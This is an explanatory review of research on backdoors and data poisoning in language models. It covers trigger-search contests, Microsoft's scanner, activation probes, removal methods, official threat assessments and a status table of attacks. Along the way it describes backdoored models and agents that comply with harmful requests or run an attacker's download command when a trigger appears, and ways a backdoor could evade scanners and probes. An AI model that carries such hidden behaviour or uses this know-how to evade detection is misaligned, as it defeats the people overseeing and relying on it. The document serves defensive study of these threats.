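*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find triggers in five Llama 2 chatbots with 7 billion parameters each. The organisers had poisoned 25% of the preference data, so that a secret string at the end of any harmful request made the chatbot comply. The teams knew what the backdoor did, and a separate model scored how harmful each answer was. Of the 12 entries, one contained one exact trigger and another that was missing only its final exclamation mark.

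Trying every string would have been hopeless. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible strings of five tokens. The two best teams narrowed the search by comparing the chatbots with one another. A language model represents each token t as a list of numbers, v(t), and training changes this list most for tokens that come up often. The teams calculated the distance

‖v₁(t) − v₂(t)‖

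between the lists for the same token in two chatbots and kept the tokens with the largest distances. One team reduced the candidates to between 33 and 62 tokens for four of the chatbots. With 50 candidates, there are only about 300 million five-token strings, few enough for a guided search.

Rando and colleagues point out that a real inspector is unlikely to have several copies of a model that differ only in their poison. A successful search is also hard to interpret. For one chatbot, a team found a string that produced more harmful answers than the planted trigger did, though the two had no tokens in common. Optimised strings can also produce harmful answers from chatbots without a backdoor, so finding one does not prove that someone planted it. The contest included no clean chatbots, so it did not measure false alarms.

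Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tested methods for an inspector who already knows what harmful action to look for and wants to find the situation that triggers it, such as the year being 2028. The methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Microsoft's scanner for open models

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that needs neither a clean copy of the model nor knowledge of the trigger. It works because backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples. If a chatbot receives only the marker that opens a user's turn, it will make up the rest of the conversation, and a backdoored chatbot often reproduces poisoned examples, including the trigger.

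The scanner collects 510 such outputs using different settings and picks out pieces of text that keep recurring. It then places each candidate x in front of ordinary questions and calculates a score

L(x) = γA + δH + ζD,

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A measures how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt, H measures how random the output is, and D measures how likely the model's normal answer remains. A trigger tends to lower all three, because the model handles it almost separately from the question and switches to a narrow set of answers. The scanner takes the ten candidates with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

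The researchers tested two backdoors, one that made a model repeat a fixed hostile phrase and one that made it write insecure code. The table also gives their results for ICLScan, an earlier method that requires knowing what the backdoor does.

| Model | Parameters | Fixed phrase: detected | Insecure code: detected | ICLScan, fixed phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 5 of 6 | not tested | 4 of 6 |
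| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | not tested | 0 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 12 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 1 of 1 | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 | 5 of 12 |
| OpenHermes | 13 billion | 1 of 1 | not tested | not tested |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 of 3 | not tested | not tested |

In total, the scanner caught 36 of 41 fixed-phrase backdoors and 5 of 6 insecure-code backdoors, with no clear trend by model size. It did not need to recover the exact trigger, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

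The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but this is a small sample. Even if it wrongly flagged 20% of clean models, it would flag none of 13 about one time in 18. The false-alarm rate matters a great deal for sites that host many models. Suppose 10 of 100,000 models have a backdoor, and the scanner catches 9 of them but also flags 1% of clean models. It would raise about 1,009 alarms, of which only 9 would be real.

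The results cover only backdoors with fixed triggers, planted by fine-tuning, where poison makes up a much larger share of the data than it would in web text. A model trained on web text may not memorise a few hundred poisoned documents among billions well enough to recite them. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make it harder to find.

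*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a backdoored model reveals its backdoor in text it generates without a prompt. The trigger depended on meaning: the backdoor responded to people who seemed obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The texts were short and the test used only part of Microsoft's method, but the result suggests that Microsoft's scanner would have little relevant text to analyze.

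Microsoft recommends the scanner as one defence among several. The scanner requires the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on a commercial model they can reach only through a company's service.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Another approach is to look for signs of a backdoor in the numbers a model computes while it answers, called its activations. The simplest detector is a linear probe. If h is the list of activations for an answer, the probe calculates

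s = w·h

and raises an alarm when s is above a chosen threshold. Researchers find the weights w by comparing activations from two sets of examples.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an earlier study in which such probes detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Their AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, was above 99%. Some worked without examples of the trigger, using only general pairs of contrasting text. The 2026 paper notes that the result may not hold for other model families or for a backdoor trained to evade a known probe.

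A probe can detect a backdoor only when the trigger is in use. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider such methods unrealistic for scanning a model in advance, because the inspector would need prompts that activate the backdoor. A company could instead run a probe continuously on its deployed model, which might catch the first attack but would not reveal a backdoor that nobody had yet used.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless backdoors that switch the language of a model's output. It broke the activations of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters into simpler patterns. Some of these patterns separated prompts containing the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the response. Switching off such a pattern may therefore leave the backdoor working.

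*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examined models with 1 to 24 billion parameters that had backdoors inserted during pretraining. The parts that processed the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally determine the output language. A search for a separate, suspicious component might therefore miss such a backdoor, and removing the shared parts could damage the model's ordinary abilities.

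### Disabling a backdoor without knowing the trigger

Detection would matter less if defenders could remove backdoors without finding them first. In November, *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026) reported on three new methods. One removes suspicious directions from an adapter, which cut attack success from nearly 100% to below 10%. Another adds several blocks to the model before fine-tuning and steers any backdoor into one of them, which the developer then switches off. In most tests on four model families, attack success fell to between 0% and 10%.

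The third method is for developers who don't know the trigger and have no clean copy of the model. They make several copies of the suspect model, plant a different backdoor in each, and see which internal components change every time. They then suppress those components in the suspect model and briefly retrain it on ordinary tasks to restore its quality. This worked against backdoors that changed answers, caused needless refusals or added dangerous code. The method relies on the unknown backdoor using the same components as the planted ones, and an attacker could try to build one that doesn't. Antipov's report doesn't give model sizes or false-alarm rates for any of the three methods.

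The arithmetic behind removing a direction is simple. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) describes a version for adapters that runs 12 ordinary instructions with and without each of six added phrases, which gives 72 differences in the adapter's output. It then finds the direction u, of length 1, along which these differences vary most. An adapter's output y can be replaced by

y′ = y − (u·y)u,

which has no component along u. If the backdoor acts entirely along u, it stops working. If its effect is the vector (3, 1) and u is (1, 0), however, (0, 1) remains, and this may or may not be enough to change the answer. The six phrases can be known triggers, guesses or harmless polite remarks, so the method does not strictly require the trigger. As the title suggests, the study is also concerned with when a suppressed backdoor can become active again.

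Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, likewise repair adapters by adjusting their directions relative to a trusted base model. They tested five attacks on three models and built each patch in less than 20 seconds. Repairs this fast could be routine for anyone who downloads adapters. The method would not help if the base model had a backdoor from pretraining, because it uses that model as its reference for good behaviour.

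### What the absence of cases is worth

A scan that finds nothing should lower suspicion of a backdoor, but by how much depends on the scan's chance of finding one. If p is the probability of a backdoor before the scan and d is the share of backdoors that the scan would catch, the probability after a clean result is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p),

assuming no false alarms. Take p = 10% and d = 30%, which are purely illustrative figures. Among 1,000 such models, 100 would have a backdoor, and the scan would catch 30 of them. Of the 970 models that passed, 70 would still have one, or about 7%. The clean result has lowered a 10% suspicion by less than three percentage points.

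A better scan lowers the same suspicion further, to about 1.3% if d = 88%, the rate at which Microsoft's scanner caught fixed-phrase backdoors. But if half of the backdoors an attacker might plausibly use are kinds the scanner cannot detect, d is only 44% and the suspicion stays near 6%. Running the same scanner again would not find them. For the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues proved no efficient test can find, d is practically zero.

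The same reasoning applies to the lack of public cases, where d is the chance that someone would have noticed a backdoor in a commercial model and told the public. This chance is probably low, because ordinary users are unlikely to type a secret trigger, outsiders cannot scan the model's files, and a company that found a backdoor might prefer to remove it quietly. An attacker could also be waiting to use the backdoor. The lack of cases is better evidence against poisoning that damages a model's answers for everyone, since millions of people would see the result. A slight bias towards one product or government could still go unnoticed for a long time.

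Developers could measure d instead of guessing it. If they planted harmless backdoors during pretraining, as Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest, a separate team could try to find them without knowing the triggers. The share the team found would show how strongly a clean scan of that model suggests it has no backdoors, at least of those kinds.

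## How laboratories, governments and researchers rate the threat

Official bodies treat data poisoning as a real weakness of AI systems, but they disagree about how practical it is. Much of the disagreement arises because they are judging different steps of an attack.

### Official assessments

In the March 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues wrote that poisoning attacks on generative AI "may be practical" because they need only a relatively small part of the dataset. They relied on academic work, including studies in which researchers bought expired domains and poisoned instruction data. They described the amount of poison as a share of the data because the 250-document result came out about seven months later.

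They also warned that finding poison in a large training corpus "may be very difficult". Their advice therefore includes designing applications as if the model were an untrusted component, citing the machine-learning principles of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. This protects users even if nobody finds the poison, because the application limits what a compromised model can do.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, ranked prompt injection first and data and model poisoning fourth in its 2025 list of ten risks for language-model applications. The list is a guide to help developers set priorities, not a count of incidents. Japan AISI's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* also includes data poisoning, but it draws on academic papers as well as other sources, so a "known" attack may never have been used outside a laboratory.

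*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, calls poisoning of web-scale datasets "theoretically feasible and increasingly practical". It relies heavily on Carlini's work, which it credits with showing that attackers can steer language models by altering their training data. The web-scale study by Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could tamper with real datasets, but the models it poisoned were ones that match pictures with captions, not language models.

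The International AI Safety Report, which has advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, gave two different impressions of the threat within three months. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, November 2025) took the 250-document result as a sign that poisoning could cost far less than building or maintaining strong defences. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) said that the practical feasibility of tampering, which means interfering with a system's development to change how it later behaves, "has not been established".

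These statements are compatible, because 250 documents may be easy to write but still fail to get through a commercial developer's whole process and work. For the February assessment, Bengio and colleagues relied on a survey of backdoor research and on *Sleeper Agents*, which showed that models can learn simple hidden objectives. They added that some researchers expect more capable models to carry out more sophisticated hidden behaviour, while others expect security measures to prevent tampering. They cited a 2025 paper from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, for both views, and it was their only source for the second. The report therefore gives little idea of how many experts hold either view.

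The assessments are also less independent than they look. Xander Davies co-wrote the NIST taxonomy and the 250-document study. Hyrum Anderson co-wrote the taxonomy and the study of expired domains, and Vasilios Mavroudis worked on the 250-document study and the 2026 International AI Safety Report. This overlap is normal in a small field, but it means that repeating a finding in several official documents does not confirm it several times.

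### Company assessments

Anthropic, which helped run the 250-document study, drew a different conclusion from it than the November update did. The company called poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the developer can inspect both the data and the finished model after the attacker has chosen the poison. It also argued that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the training data, not producing enough of it.

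Neither the update nor Anthropic measured how much effort attack and defence take. The update compared the small number of documents an attack needs with the general effort of defence, while Anthropic considered whether the attacker or the developer acts first. Acting second helps a developer only if its inspection can find the poison, and current detection methods work mainly on simple backdoors.

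Companies' safety frameworks describe how they will manage the risks of more capable models. In the examples that Bengio and colleagues give from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, a company adds safeguards when a model may be able to help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Testing for this ability would not reveal a backdoor. Hu and colleagues tested their poisoned agents on ordinary tasks and concluded that such tests give "no hint that the backdoor is present".

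### Predictions about commercial models

Souly and colleagues concluded that poisoning becomes easier as models grow, but cautioned in the same paper that they "do not demonstrate any successful end-to-end poisoning attacks", since they had not tested realistic post-training.

Hu and colleagues did test post-training and made the bolder prediction that the vulnerability will be "at least as severe at production scale". That is a long extrapolation from models with at most 4 billion parameters, and the trend behind it may depend on the fact that they trained every model on the same amount of text. Souly and colleagues' narrower finding has better support because they scaled the data as developers do.

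Nicholas Carlini and Javier Rando worked on both papers, so the two do not represent opposing camps. Hu and colleagues think the most important open question is whether a backdoor's persistence follows any known law of how abilities grow with scale. If it did, developers could estimate the risk to a large model from a series of small ones.

### The case for taking poisoning seriously now

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early can lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed. Several features of poisoning make waiting riskier than with an ordinary software flaw.

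One poisoned corpus can affect very many people. By early 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues, and many businesses build their own products on the same few models. An attack's reach depends on its design. A bias that needs no trigger could affect anyone who asks about the subject, whereas a backdoor with a secret trigger affects only people the attacker can get the trigger to.

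Poison can also be expensive to remove. A company can block a malicious web page as soon as it finds one, but a backdoor is part of the model's parameters. In the worst case, the developer would have to find the poison and retrain the model. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. If the developer has released the parameters, it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

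Anand (2026) warned businesses in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* that malicious data can stay in a system indefinitely. But training on clean data can weaken some backdoors, especially if it directly opposes the hidden behaviour. Developers are more likely to retrain a model when they know that something is wrong but don't know what the hidden behaviour is.

A backdoor can do more harm in an agent, because an agent can act on what it has learned. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, lists planning, tool use, commands, stored memories and data theft among the things a backdoor could affect. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the planted command downloads a script from the attacker's website. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time after the model's release, so the harm does not have to be chosen when the poison is written. Bengio and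 colleagues add that a compromised AI system in an organisation's cyber defences could expose the organisation to other attacks.

Finally, testing may miss a rare trigger that real users will meet. If a trigger appears in a share q of ordinary prompts, the chance that it appears at least once in N random test prompts is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

Suppose that one prompt in ten million contains the trigger. A test with a million prompts has only about a 10% chance of including it, but a service that handles a billion prompts a day would receive it about 100 times daily. If the trigger is a secret string that only the attacker would send, testing with ordinary prompts won't find it, however many are used.

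### Doubts and replies

Attackers often have easier options than poisoning. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that skilled attackers could still get past models' safeguards about half the time when given ten tries. Someone who wants harmful answers can also download an open model and remove its safeguards, rather than wait months for a company to train on poisoned text.

However, poisoning can do some things these methods cannot. A prompt injection has to reach the victim's agent, whereas one of Hu and colleagues' triggers was a file path that the victim would type in a normal request. Prompt injection against the best-defended agents has also become much harder since 2025, which makes other routes relatively more attractive.

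A poisoner also knows little about the target model. Hu and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows neither the model's design nor its training method, and cannot see the result before release. Anthropic's view that poisoning favours the defender rests partly on this disadvantage, but the attack in Hu and colleagues' experiment worked without that knowledge. An attacker could rehearse on small open models and try the trigger after the target's release. If the attempt failed, the attacker would lose little but would have to wait for another training run to try again.

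Developers' private filters may remove the poison before training. Bengio and colleagues describe data filtering as an effective way to prevent some unwanted abilities, and nobody outside the companies knows how well their filters would catch a backdoor. Hu and colleagues reply that the filters would need to catch almost everything. If an attacker gets M documents as far as the filter and the attack needs k of them to survive, the filter has to remove more than

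1 − k/M

of them. For an attack that needs 250 documents, that means more than 90% if the attacker supplies 2,500, and more than 99% if the attacker supplies 25,000. Supplying more documents takes more work and may attract attention, so filtering still raises the cost of an attack.

According to Bengio and colleagues, filtering seems to work better against broad areas of knowledge than against narrow behaviours, and a backdoor is a very narrow behaviour. Poison written as ordinary prose also contains few unusual patterns for a filter to detect. But developers who rewrite web pages before training would probably destroy most triggers made of strange characters, even if they did not suspect an attack.

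Post-training may erase any poisoning that gets through, as it nearly did with one jailbreak backdoor. Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor survived post-training, but that attack used a very large number of documents. In their much smaller test with a rare string, the finished agent seldom produced the command.

The hardest doubt to answer is that researchers have planted only simple behaviours, and only in small models. Anthropic itself described the gibberish attack as a simple backdoor with low stakes. Trade journalists have sometimes left out this qualification. Anand's article, for example, includes the line that fewer than 300 files can "mislead" a language model, but the backdoor made models produce nonsense rather than believable falsehoods.

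Hu and colleagues partly answer this doubt with a backdoor that could do serious harm. They used another language model to check the commands that the agents wrote after seeing the file path, and it classified 98.5% as commands that would download and run the attacker's script. But the command was always the same string. They did not show that pretraining poison could teach an agent to adapt its commands to the computer it was using, or to recognise a trigger with several conditions. They are particularly concerned about a coding agent that hides a different flaw in each program it edits, but it is still unknown whether poison could plant that behaviour as durably.

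### Three meanings of "speculative"

People who call these attacks speculative may mean that nobody has shown that they work, that researchers have shown this only in small models, or that they work in large models but no attacker has used them. For the last group, the table counts deployed products of any size as well as large models, because some widely used image-recognition systems are small.

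| Attack | Status | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages that pass a company's filters and leave a working backdoor in its finished model | Never shown | Separate tests of the individual steps |
| Pretraining poison that teaches an agent to adapt its harmful actions | Never shown | A backdoor with one fixed command |
| Backdoors from poisoned pretraining text | Shown only in small models | Models with up to 13 billion parameters |
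| Preferences planted in pretraining text | Shown only in small models | Models with up to 7 billion parameters |
| Backdoors that no efficient test can find | Shown only in small models | Proofs for restricted types of network |
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | Shown in large models, no confirmed attack | Tests on OpenAI's commercial models |
| Altered model files | Shown in large models, no confirmed attack | An open model with 176 billion parameters |
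| Poisoned pictures | Shown in deployed models, no confirmed damage to a commercial generator | Tests on Stable Diffusion XL |
| Optimised text suffixes | Shown in large models, no confirmed attack | Tests on commercial chatbots in 2023 |
| Optimised changes to images | Shown in deployed systems, no confirmed attack | Altered images that made self-driving cars swerve |
| Jailbreaks and prompt injection in ordinary language | No longer speculative | Successful attacks on real products |

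Vassilev and colleagues write that altered images have made self-driving cars swerve into lanes of oncoming traffic. They use this example to show that attacks on machine learning can work under real-world conditions. The example does not show the same for poisoning language models, which requires a different kind of access and causes a different kind of failure.

The International AI Safety Report stated that the feasibility of tampering had not been established. Researchers have since put a working backdoor into a large open model by changing less than a thousandth of its parameters, so the statement no longer holds for a supplier who controls the model's files. It still holds for an outsider who wants to plant a backdoor in a leading commercial model but can only post text on the web.
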